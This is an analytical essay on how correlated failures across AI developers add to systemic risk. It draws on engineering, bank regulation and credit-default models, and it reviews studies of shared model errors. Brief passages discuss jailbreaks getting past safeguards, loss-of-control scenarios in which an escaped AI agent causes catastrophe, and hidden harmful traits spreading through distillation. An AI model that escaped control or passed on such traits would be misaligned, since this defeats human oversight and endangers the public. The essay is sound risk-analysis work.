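The expected number of failures is about 0.05 in all three cases, so if five failures were exactly five times as bad as one, correlation wouldn't matter. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes measuring misuse risk as expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success, added up across types of attack. One could add the expected harm from different developers in the same way without knowing how their failures are correlated. But expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A 1% chance of a million deaths and a certainty of 10,000 deaths have the same expected harm, but few governments would treat them alike.

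Engineers worry about common causes of failure mainly because their systems have backups. Zio (2025) explains in lecture slides that dependent failures can defeat redundant barriers, so ignoring them leads to "gross underestimation of risk". A nuclear plant with two cooling pumps may need only one to work, but a fault that stops both removes the protection the second pump was meant to provide.

AI developers aren't always backups for one another. If one developer's model helps a terrorist build a weapon, four well-protected models elsewhere don't undo the damage. Reliability engineers would call this a five-out-of-five system, meaning that all five components must work. It would be a mistake to apply engineers' dislike of common causes of failure to AI developers without first asking whether the others can make up for one developer's failure.

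A limit on catastrophes that a developer's own models cause covers cases where one failure is enough. It leaves out a catastrophe that happens only when three developers fail together, because no single developer would have caused it. To estimate this risk, a regulator would need figures for smaller failures that society could absorb if they came one at a time.

### Misuse

For a biological attack, it is usually enough for one developer's safeguards to fail, because the attackers need only one model that gives them the missing help. For such attackers, a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that works on all five models is hardly worse than one that works on a single model.

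Once one developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can reliably take them back. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that if several people can each take a step alone, and each acts on their own judgement, the step will happen more often than is best, even if they all want only the common good. Suppose a certain kind of model is too dangerous to publish, and each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 41% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all rely on one joint assessment that is just as accurate.

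Misuse doesn't fit the simple model in one respect, because attackers can switch developers. The criminal group in the earlier example had a 5% chance of getting help from one of five developers. If one developer shut down, the group could turn to the other four, so the total might stay at 5% while the risk at each remaining developer rose to 1.25%. All four would then be over their 1% limit, although their models hadn't changed. When attackers can switch freely, the total depends less on the number of developers than on how easy it is to get help from the least protected one.

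Society already absorbs many ordinary cyberattacks each year, and up to a point, total damage grows in proportion to their number. But the people who repair hacked systems can handle only so many cases at once. If the same flaw let criminals misuse every developer's models in the same week, hospitals and companies might wait much longer for help, and each attack would do more damage. The squared cost is therefore a better guide than the plain average for large waves of attacks.

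### Loss of control

One failure is also enough to cause catastrophe in the most extreme accounts of losing control of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control, in which a single AI agent takes actions that end in catastrophe. The agent only has to be able to make and carry out plans that lead to that result, whether or not it intends it. In the paper's example, a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons and builds drones, and humanity dies out.

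If that is the danger, sharing methods could reduce the yearly risk even if the shared methods were no safer than separate ones, because the failures would overlap. The most direct way to lower the risk further would be to have fewer developers build such systems, or to set a much lower limit for each.

But the argument depends on the first failure being beyond recovery. If an escaped system is only moderately capable, people could use other developers' models to find it, patch the weaknesses it exploits, and keep essential services running. A flaw that made all those models unreliable at the same time could then turn a containable escape into a catastrophe. The same applies if people gradually lose control by handing more and more of the economy to AI systems. They might cope if one developer's systems started to behave badly, but not if nearly all developers' systems did.

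The right description depends on how large an advantage the first escaped system would have over everyone else, including other AI systems. The number of developers is the main concern if that advantage would be sudden and overwhelming, but shared flaws are a greater concern if the contest would be slower.

### Infrastructure failure

When the danger is that AI services stop working, it usually takes several failures to cause harm. A bank that loses access to one model can switch to another if it has prepared. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that most companies that build applications on AI models keep backups with different providers, ready to take over. Providers also run several families of models, which fail in different ways. One provider's failure therefore wouldn't take down every application at once.

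These backups protect only against faults in the models or at the companies that supply them. Many businesses may use the same application or software tool, and a bug in it can affect all of them, whichever models they use. The paper mentions a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could expose customers' data.

A backup can also fail at the same time as the service it backs up. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*, and Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*). A company that relied on Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup would have lost both. Walker notes that outages are common but all three going down at once is unusual. If each service were down 1% of the time and their outages were independent, all three would be down together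 for only about 30 seconds a year.

Some infrastructure failures may need only one developer to fail. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, warn that a mistake in a power grid run by many AI systems could cause a widespread blackout. One developer's failure may be enough if its model controls a part of the grid that nothing else can replace. The risk depends on whether something else can take over in time, which can vary from one hospital or power company to the next.

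### What the simple model leaves out

The calculations so far treat the developers as separate sources of risk that may share a cause. They leave out how the developers affect one another.

One omission is that a failure can spread. Zio distinguishes common-cause failures, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, from cascading failures, such as the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. In a cascade, components share a load, and the loss of one puts more strain on the rest. AI services could fail in either way. A supplier they all rely on might break down, or the users of a failed service might crowd onto the others and overload them. Customers would see much the same thing, but having the services use different suppliers would help only with the first kind of failure, and spare capacity would help mainly with the second.

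A cascade can add a lot of risk without changing the chance of a first failure. Suppose each of the five developers starts with an independent 1% risk of failure, but the first failure raises the risk at each of the other four to 10% for the rest of the year. The chance of a first failure is still 4.9%, but if one happens, there is a 34% chance that at least one other developer fails too. The cascade therefore raises the chance of two or more failures from 0.098% to about 1.7%, and each developer's overall risk from 1% to nearly 1.4%. A developer that tests its systems only under normal conditions would still report 1%.

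Another omission is harm from models used in combination, as when a criminal uses two models with different strengths. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that errors acceptable in one system may also compound across a network of systems. Darius and colleagues describe trading agents on an energy market that all follow the same signals and make prices unstable, even though none has malfunctioned.

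Adding up the five developers' risks gives an upper limit on the total only if every catastrophe counts as some developer's failure. If two models are harmless separately but dangerous together, both developers can correctly report zero risk while the public faces a real one. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of developers. Five developers make ten pairs, and ten developers make 45, though most pairs may add no risk.

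Competition can also raise each developer's own risk. In Gan's model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A company that moves faster has a better chance of winning the market but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them, so each bears only part of the extra danger it creates.

Gan's main calculation separates the effect of companies going faster from the effect of having more of them. At any given speed, it keeps the industry's total risk the same however many companies there are. The risk of catastrophe still rises from 53% with two competing companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five, only because they go faster. With three companies, a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 6%. In another version, each new company adds a fixed amount of danger. Companies may then slow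 down as more join, but the total risk still rises with each one, from one company to five.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three companies would spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, but even the direction depends on assuming that slower development is safer.

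A firm limit would stop competition from pushing each developer's risk above 1%, but competition can weaken the limit. Suppose a sixth developer enters the market and all six let their risk rise to 1.5%. The chance of at least one failure rises from 4.9% to 8.7%. If all six had stayed at 1%, it would have risen only to 5.9%, so most of the increase comes from the weaker limits.

Learning from a first serious failure could instead make further failures less likely. The other developers might pause, look for the same fault in their own systems and fix it, or governments might make them do so. If everyone reacted quickly and well, the 0.098% chance of two or more independent failures in the same year would fall close to zero. With β at 10%, the chance of two or more failures would fall only from 0.18% to about 0.1%, because a shared cause that hits all five developers at once leaves no time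 to react. Learning also can't prevent the first failure, which may already be a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one failure stays at 4.9% for independent developers however quickly the others learn.

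## What did credit markets show about judging risk firm by firm?

Decades before AI developers existed, bank regulators faced the same question of whether a system is safe if every firm in it stays within its own limit. Researchers have also used lenders' long records of defaults, or failures to repay debt, to study how often firms get into trouble together. Both groups found that judging firms one at a time can miss much of the risk.

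### From single banks to the whole system

*Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000) distinguished two ways to supervise banks. Microprudential supervision tries to limit the chance that any individual bank fails, mainly to protect its depositors. Macroprudential supervision tries to limit the damage to the economy when a large part of the financial system gets into trouble. Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compared banks to the securities in an investor's portfolio. A macroprudential supervisor cares about the performance of the whole portfolio, while a microprudential one gives each security equal and separate attention.

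A supervisor can limit banks' probability of insolvency using a microprudential or a macroprudential approach. Under the microprudential approach, the supervisor gives every bank the same limit, and the risk to the system is whatever those limits add up to. Under the macroprudential approach, the supervisor first decides how likely a system-wide crisis may be, given what it would cost, and then derives each bank's limit from that. *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation* (Borio, 2003) proposes basing each bank's limit on how much it adds to the risk of the whole system. A safety threshold for each AI developer is microprudential in this sense, while a target for the whole system is macroprudential.

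Crockett concluded that the acceptable probability of a systemic crisis should be lower than the acceptable probability of trouble at any single bank, because a crisis costs far more. Per-developer thresholds can reverse that order. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the five independent AI developers together pose a 4.9% risk, while each developer's limit is 1%.

Borio also argued that the soundness of every bank is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound system. An occasional bank failure does little harm, and a supervisor who tries to prevent every failure will protect banks from the consequences of their own bad decisions. Keeping each bank sound may also not be enough, because the steps that protect one bank can hurt the rest. In a recession, a bank sensibly becomes stricter about lending, but if all banks do this, the economy shrinks further and more of their existing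 borrowers default.

Crockett warned that supervisors often judge a bank by how far it departs from the average of its peers, which assumes that the average is right. He thought markets were reasonably good at telling which of two borrowers was riskier, but much worse at judging how much risk everyone was taking in absolute terms. Indicators of risk were often lowest near the peak of a boom, when the danger was greatest. An AI developer that justifies its model by comparing it with competitors' models has the same problem, because the comparison doesn't show whether all the models are too risky.

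Supervisors were slow to get the information they needed to judge risk across the whole financial system. The BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) describes the available indicators as firm-level data scaled up to the whole system, with no information on how risks were distributed or might interact. Knight followed up Crockett's speech in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (2006), published the year before the global financial crisis began. Knight welcomed the progress since 2000 but still saw analytical, institutional and political obstacles.

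### How 1% becomes 14.6% in a bad year

If defaults were independent, a lender with many thousands of loans, each with a 1% chance of default, would lose very close to 1% of them every year. But a recession hurts most borrowers at once. *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value* (Vasicek, 2002) gives the standard model of this effect, which Vasicek first worked out in 1987.

The model gives each borrower i a score, X, for how well its assets do over the period:

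Xᵢ = √ρ · Y + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ

Y is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The asset correlation, ρ, determines how much the economy affects each borrower's score. When ρ is 0 the scores are independent, and when it is 1 they are identical. A borrower defaults if its score falls below a cut-off, which Vasicek sets so that the overall probability of default is p.

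Once we know the state of the economy, only the borrowers' own luck remains, and that is independent. In a very large portfolio, the share of loans that default is therefore almost exactly the probability of default in that economy:

p(Y) = N( (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ · Y) / √(1 − ρ) )

Here N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below x, and N⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

For loans with a 1% default rate and an asset correlation of 0.2, the cut-off, N⁻¹(0.01), is −2.326. In a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse, Y is −3.09. The top of the fraction is then −2.326 + 0.447 × 3.09, or −0.944. Dividing by √0.8 gives −1.056, and the chance of a draw below that is about 14.6%, so about one loan in seven defaults, although each had only a 1% chance of default beforehand.

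When the economy is exactly average, only about 0.5% of the loans default. The average over all years is 1% because a few years have far more defaults than the rest, so a lender with data from only a short run of good years would probably underestimate even that average.

The result also depends heavily on the correlation, ρ. In the same one-in-a-thousand year, just under 8% of the loans default if ρ is 0.1, and about 32% if it is 0.4. Vasicek calculates that if ρ is 0.4, a lender needs capital equal to 11 times the standard deviation of its losses to keep its own chance of failure at one in a thousand. A lender that assumed its losses followed a bell curve would hold only 3.1 times. An inspector who examined the loans one by one would see a 1% risk on each, whatever the correlation.

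We can use the same model for the five AI developers, with "the economy" standing for whatever they have in common. If each has a 1% risk of failure and ρ is 0.2, the chance of at least one failure is about 4.7%, close to what it would be if the developers were independent. The chance of two or more failures is about 0.29%, three times what it would be under independence. The chance that all five fail is about one in 2 million.

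That last number deserves little trust because it depends heavily on the choice of model. In this example, the correlation between failures is only about 0.024, much lower than the 0.2 between the underlying scores. The beta-factor model from the nuclear industry produces the same failure correlation if a shared cause accounts for 2.4% of each developer's risk. The two models then give the same chance of failure for each developer and each pair of developers, but the beta-factor model puts the chance that all five fail at about one in 4,000, roughly 500 times higher.

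Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models*, derived exact limits on how far such answers can differ. They found that default probabilities and correlations "only very loosely determine" the probability of severe losses. Even if a regulator could measure how correlated AI developers' failures are, it would still need to know what produces the correlation, and in particular whether one cause could hit all of them at full strength.

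### Do defaults cluster more than known causes explain?

Vasicek's model assumes that borrowers default independently of each other once we know the state of the economy. In *Common Failings* (2007), Das, Duffie and colleagues tested a broader version of this assumption on 2,770 American non-financial companies, 495 of which defaulted between 1979 and 2004.

They estimated each company's risk of default month by month from its debts, the value and volatility of its assets, its recent share returns, interest rates and the stock market. They then divided the 26 years into periods of unequal length, so that the estimates implied the same number of defaults in each. A period might be very short during a recession. If the measured factors explained all the clustering, the actual number of defaults would differ between periods only by chance. For periods with eight expected defaults, the variance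 (a measure of how widely the counts spread) should then have been about eight, but it was almost 15. For periods with ten expected defaults, it was 20 instead of ten.

Das and colleagues discuss two explanations besides shared exposure to the economy. One default may directly cause another, as when the Penn Central railway collapsed in 1970. Or a default may reveal a problem that other companies already had. After Enron and WorldCom failed, investors learned that the two companies' accounts had been unreliable and had reason to question other companies' accounts. A serious failure at one AI developer could similarly reveal that its competitors rely on the same faulty test. Earlier estimates of the competitors' risk would then have been too low, even though the risk itself had not risen.

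Das and colleagues needed to add an unexplained correlation of only 1% to 4% to match the data, compared with roughly 14% to 20% in earlier research that had not removed the effect of measured factors. They accept that their estimates may have left out a relevant variable. Growth in industrial production appeared to be one, but including it didn't remove the clustering. A reply, *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, modified their tests and reached the opposite conclusion.

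But a small unexplained correlation can matter a lot for extreme losses. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) added to the model a hidden factor that affects all companies and changes over time. The model estimates this factor from the timing of defaults, so if more companies fail than their accounts and share prices would suggest, the estimated default risk of the other companies rises. The average default rate at the factor's peak was at least double the rate at its lowest point.

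For example, 1,813 of the companies were active at the start of 1998. Using only the information available then, the model with the hidden factor gave a 5% chance that more than 216 of them would default within five years. The actual number was 195, which was high but well within the model's range. Without the hidden factor, the model would have given almost no chance of so many defaults. Duffie and colleagues conclude that standard methods underestimated extreme losses on typical portfolios by a factor of about ten.

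I think we should allow for a hidden factor, even though the statistical dispute isn't settled. Lenders had 25 years of data and strong financial reasons to find every relevant variable, and they still seem to have missed some. Developers and regulators know less about what causes AI failures than lenders knew about defaults, so they should expect to miss more.

### How structured debt lost its ratings

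Credit-rating agencies grade debt from AAA, the safest, down through BBB, the lowest investment grade, to "junk". For most of their history, they rated one borrower at a time. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) point out in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that the agencies therefore did not have to judge whether borrowers would default together. Then banks asked them to rate structured debt, which required that judgment.

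To create structured debt, a bank pools many loans and sells claims on the pool, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. Coval and colleagues give the example of a pool of two bonds that each pay $1 and have a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche pays $1 only if neither bond defaults, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both do. The senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing if the defaults are independent, but a 10% chance, the same as each bond alone, if the bonds always default together.

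By pooling more loans, banks could turn a larger share of risky debt into apparently safe tranches. They could also combine the middle-rated tranches from several deals and divide them again. About 60% of structured products worldwide had an AAA rating, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and the default correlation within a pool was 0.2. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, and received the lowest investment-grade rating. When they combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it the same way, the new pool's middle tranche received an AAA rating.

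That rating depended heavily on the assumed correlation and default rate. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.2 to 0.4 took the new tranche from AAA to a B grade, well inside junk. At 0.6, it had a C grade and had lost a quarter of its expected payoff. These are fairly large errors in the correlation, but the tranche was even more sensitive to the default rate. Raising that rate from 5% to 7.5% barely affected the ratings of the bonds themselves, but it took the tranche from AAA to the BBB range. At 10%, the tranche lost half its expected payoff and fell below the lowest grade on the rating scale.

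Changing the correlation did not affect the expected payoff of a whole pool of bonds. It only moved losses from the junior investors to the senior ones, who had paid for safety. Anyone who tracked only the average would have missed the change, and the same is true of the expected number of AI failures.

The simulation assumed zero correlation between different pools throughout. In reality, many pools contained subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) from similar places and years. Large-scale lending to these borrowers was also new, so there was little history from which to estimate how they would behave. When house prices fell, many borrowers defaulted together. Of 30 AAA-rated tranches of this kind that Merrill Lynch brought to market in 2007, 27 were later downgraded to junk.

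Arguing that AI developers are very unlikely to fail at the same time is like rating a senior tranche, which loses money only if many of the underlying loans default. The argument can be right, but it requires an estimate of how correlated the developers' failures are, and even good evidence about each developer separately can't provide that.

### Why banks may choose to fail together

Unlike the borrowers in Vasicek's model, the banks in Acharya's *A Theory of Systemic Risk and Design of Prudential Bank Regulation* (2009) can choose how correlated they are with each other, by deciding whether to invest in the same things as their competitors.

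Two things push banks towards the same investments. Banks have limited liability, so the owners of a failed bank lose what they put in but don't pay for the rest of the damage. One bank's failure can also hurt the survivors, for instance by raising their borrowing costs.

Suppose each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing, and its owners earn 10 if both banks survive, 6 if only their own survives, and nothing if their own fails. If the failures are independent, each bank's owners can expect 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6), or 8.64. If the banks make identical investments and always fail together, a surviving bank is never hurt by the other's failure, so its owners can expect 0.9 × 10, or 9. Both banks' owners therefore prefer identical investments, which raise the chance that both banks fail from 1% to 10%.

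A limit on each bank's own risk can't prevent this, since that risk is 10% either way. Acharya finds that such rules can even increase systemic risk. For example, if a rule treats certain assets as safe, every bank might buy more of them to comply. Acharya proposes regulating each bank according to both its own risk and the risk it shares with other banks.

Whether AI developers have the same incentive depends on what happens to the other companies after one has an accident. If its customers move to them, each developer gains by being one that didn't fail, and so has a reason to differ from the rest. That reason is weaker if governments would respond by restricting the whole industry, because a careful developer would then suffer for a careless competitor's accident. A developer can probably also expect less blame if it was following standard industry practice when things went wrong. Crockett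 notes that people in finance follow the herd partly because they hope for this protection.

### The regulator's dilemma

Banks can also end up with similar holdings without wanting to fail together, because each spreads its money over more kinds of asset to reduce its own risk. *Inefficient Diversification* (Bimpikis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2012) shows that this diversification can make each bank less likely to fail but joint failure more likely. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines when an individual bank's interests conflict with those of the system.

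In their model, each bank divides its money among several assets and fails if its losses exceed its capital. If k banks fail, the cost to society is k to the power s. Two failures cost twice as much as one when s = 1, and eight times as much when s = 3. The squared cost used earlier for AI developers corresponds to s = 2. The regulator wants to minimise the expected cost, while each bank wants to minimise its own chance of failure.

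The simplest version has two banks and two assets. Suppose each asset has a 4% chance of losing 15% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other asset. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its money.

A bank that holds only one asset fails whenever that asset loses value, which is a 5% risk. A bank with half its money in each asset survives a 15% loss on one of them, because it loses only 7.5% overall. It fails if either asset loses 40% or both lose 15%, a risk of about 2.15%. Each bank therefore prefers to hold both assets. But two banks that do this have identical holdings, so if one fails, the other does too. If the two banks instead hold one asset each, and the assets are different, the chance that both fail is only 0.25%, though the chance that exactly one fails is 9.5%.

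| Expected cost to society | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks hold half of each asset | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| Each bank holds a different asset | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.115 |
| Both banks hold the same single asset | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

At s = 1, the cost is the number of failures. Correlation doesn't change the expected number, so anything that lowers one bank's risk without affecting another's also lowers the expected cost, and what is best for each bank is also best for the system. In this example, that is still true at s = 2, because holding both assets makes each bank so much safer. It stops being true when s is above about 2.3, where two failures are more than five times as bad as one.

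Above that point, a limit on each bank's own risk can do harm. If the regulator capped each bank's risk at 3%, both would have to hold a mixture of the two assets, and they would fail together. The arrangement with the lower expected cost would be illegal, because each bank's risk would be 5%.

Beale and colleagues also consider five banks and three assets, which is more realistic because there are too few assets for every bank to have its own. Suppose each bank puts all its money into one asset with a 5% risk. If all five choose the same asset, the expected cost at s = 2 is 1.25. If they split two, two and one across the three assets, it falls to 0.49. Each bank's own risk is 5% either way, so supervisors who looked at the banks separately couldn't tell the two cases apart.

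They summarise such arrangements with two measures. The distance, D, is how much the banks' holdings differ from one another on average. The imbalance, G, is how unevenly the banks' combined money is spread across the assets. In the two-bank example, D is zero both when the banks each split their money evenly between the assets and when they both hold the same single asset, but the second case is far more dangerous. G is zero in the first case and as high as possible in the second. When each bank holds a different asset, G is zero but D is high.

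In the models Beale and colleagues studied, the two measures largely explained the expected cost of multiple failures. A regulator could calculate both from the banks' own holdings and then reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. Beale and colleagues suggest this might make the system more stable while requiring less additional capital.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

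AI developers clearly resemble banks in some ways. Competition encourages them to take risks, they may copy one another's methods, and one developer's failure can hurt the others. Decisions that are sensible for each developer can together leave everyone worse off. But three things that bank supervisors rely on are missing or very different in AI.

The first is a record of failures. Das and colleagues could study 495 defaults and monthly share prices that gave some warning of each. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind frontier safety frameworks try to prevent, and no market price tracks the chance that one will. Smaller incidents are more common and could show which failures tend to occur together, if developers report them in a comparable way. Even in finance, the record is much better for ordinary defaults than for disasters. The economist Danielsson cites an estimate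 that a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis once every 43 years, which is too rarely to train a model well.

Balance-sheet links are another difference between banks and AI developers. Banks lend to one another and own the same assets, so supervisors can use balance sheets to trace how a loss at one would reach the rest. AI developers may share suppliers, customers and investors, and a financial shock could spread among them similarly. But a flaw in a training method doesn't appear on a balance sheet, and two developers can have the same flaw without owing each other anything or knowing about it.

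Capital buffers are probably the biggest difference between banking and AI. A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so a supervisor who is unsure about correlations can require more of it. AI has a rough equivalent for service failures, since hospitals and companies can keep spare capacity and backups, and insurance can cover some financial losses. No similar buffer exists for deaths from an engineered pandemic. Safeguards on a model reduce the chance of a disaster but do little to limit the damage afterwards. A cautious AI regulator would therefore have to lower the risk that each developer may take, or limit how many developers may take it.

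For the same reason, Crockett's complaint that microprudential supervision is too strict doesn't apply to the worst AI risks. Supervisors can let a bank fail because deposit insurance protects its customers and other banks can take over its business, but regulators can't shut down a dangerous model once its weights are public.

The cost function also changes. If one failure is already a catastrophe and further failures add little, s is close to zero, below the range in which the banks' dilemma arises. In the five-bank example, the chance of at least one failure is 5% if all the banks hold the same asset and about 14% if they spread across three. Spreading across three assets is therefore worse than holding the same one at s = 0, although it is the best arrangement at s = 2.

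An AI regulator that wanted to encourage diversity would need measures like D and G. Banks report their holdings in dollars, so their similarity is easy to calculate. A regulator could ask AI developers which base models, training data, tests and safeguards they use, but two methods with different names may have the same weakness, and two developers may get different results from the same method. It would be better to measure whether their models make the same mistakes.

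## What do AI developers share, and do their models fail together?

Models from different developers get the same questions wrong far more often than they would by chance. Researchers have found this with exam questions, numerical estimates and computer programs, but they disagree about the reason. The models may have inherited flaws from something their developers share, or the questions may just be hard.

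### What developers have in common

Some developers build on the same base model, because training one from scratch is expensive and several companies publish the weights of theirs for anyone to adapt. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six smaller reasoning models that it had built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A factual error or a weakness to a certain kind of trick in the base model can persist in every model built on it, because later training changes only part of a model's behaviour. This matters more for smaller developers and businesses that adapt open models than for leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train their own base models.

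Developers also train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. DeepSeek made its six smaller models this way, using answers from its larger R1 model. The method also works on a competitor's model, since the developer needs only the answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters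 it was one factor among several. If the accusation is even partly right, American and Chinese models probably share some mistakes, because a model trained on another's answers learns the wrong ones along with the right ones.

Distillation can even pass on traits that nobody can see in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. But the effect generally appeared only when both models started from the same base. A developer that distils a competitor's model into its own base model would therefore probably not pick up such traits, but one that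 distils one Qwen model into another might, and checking the training data wouldn't reveal them.

Developers also train their models on much of the same public web text, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. If the web repeats an error or barely covers a subject, every model trained on it is likely to be weak there. A growing share of that text comes from AI models, so developers can unintentionally train on one another's output.

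Training methods spread through published papers. In 2022 OpenAI described how it used human ratings to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant, and in 2025 DeepSeek described how it taught a model to reason by rewarding correct answers. Other developers now use versions of both. A shared method can produce the same flaw in models that have no data or weights in common. For example, if human raters prefer confident answers, every developer that trains on such ratings will push its model to sound more confident than it should.

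Finally, most developers rely on a few cloud companies and on Nvidia's chips, though Google designs its own chips and Anthropic also uses ones from Google and Amazon. A fault in these shared systems could take several services offline at once or help a thief steal several developers' models, but it wouldn't make the models behave badly in the same way. Developers also share safety tests and safeguards, which is a separate problem because a faulty test can hide flaws that the models don't share.

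### Do shared parts cause shared failures?

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether models fail together. They were concerned with cases like a job applicant whom every employer rejects because all the employers use similar software, and they built on a theory by Kleinberg and Raghavan about companies that rely on one algorithm. They divided the share of people whom every model misjudges by the share expected if the models made mistakes independently. For example, if two models each misjudge 10% of people, independent mistakes would overlap for 1%, so the score is 3 if both models misjudge the same 3%.

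In one set of experiments, researchers trained simple models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models were either all trained on one sample of people or each trained on a separate sample from the same population. They were about equally accurate either way, but models trained on the same sample generally made errors about the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew.

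The results for shared base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained image models to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models were built on CLIP, a large image model from OpenAI, and others were trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same photographs, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only pictures they had seen, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. Sharing a base model can therefore make failures coincide less if the models would otherwise all learn from the same narrow data.

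How much models' mistakes overlap also depends on how developers adapt a shared base. Mistakes overlapped more among models that added only a final layer to an unchanged base than among models whose base was fully retrained. With text, a method that changed less than 0.1% of the base's parameters led to about as little overlap as full retraining. So counting the parameters two models share doesn't show how similarly they will fail.

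These were small models built for narrow tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models that developers had released. They used the models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University, 71 models answered questions that each had three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong options, the 349 models matched in this way 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

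Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predicted a match. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only about 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5. A customer who bought two highly accurate models from different companies would therefore get less variety than they might expect.

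Some pairs of models were more alike than any known connection explains. A Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. A regulator that asked developers to list what they share could use a comparison like this to check those lists.

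Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so not all of these shared rejections were errors.

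There is a complication in comparing how similar models are. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure the agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

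Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, they agree 9 points more than expected, out of a possible 18, so the similarity is 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of 1%. The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

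Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Better models do not necessarily fail together more often, because they also make fewer mistakes. Two models that are each right 60% of the time, with a similarity of only 0.2, are both wrong on about 21% of questions, compared with 5.5% for the pair in the example above. But as models improve, a mistake by one raises the chance that another is also wrong by more, relative to the second model's usual error rate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one company's model to catch another's mistakes.

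### What if the questions are just hard?

None of these figures proves that shared data or methods cause models to fail together. If a question is hard enough, models that have nothing in common will also get it wrong.

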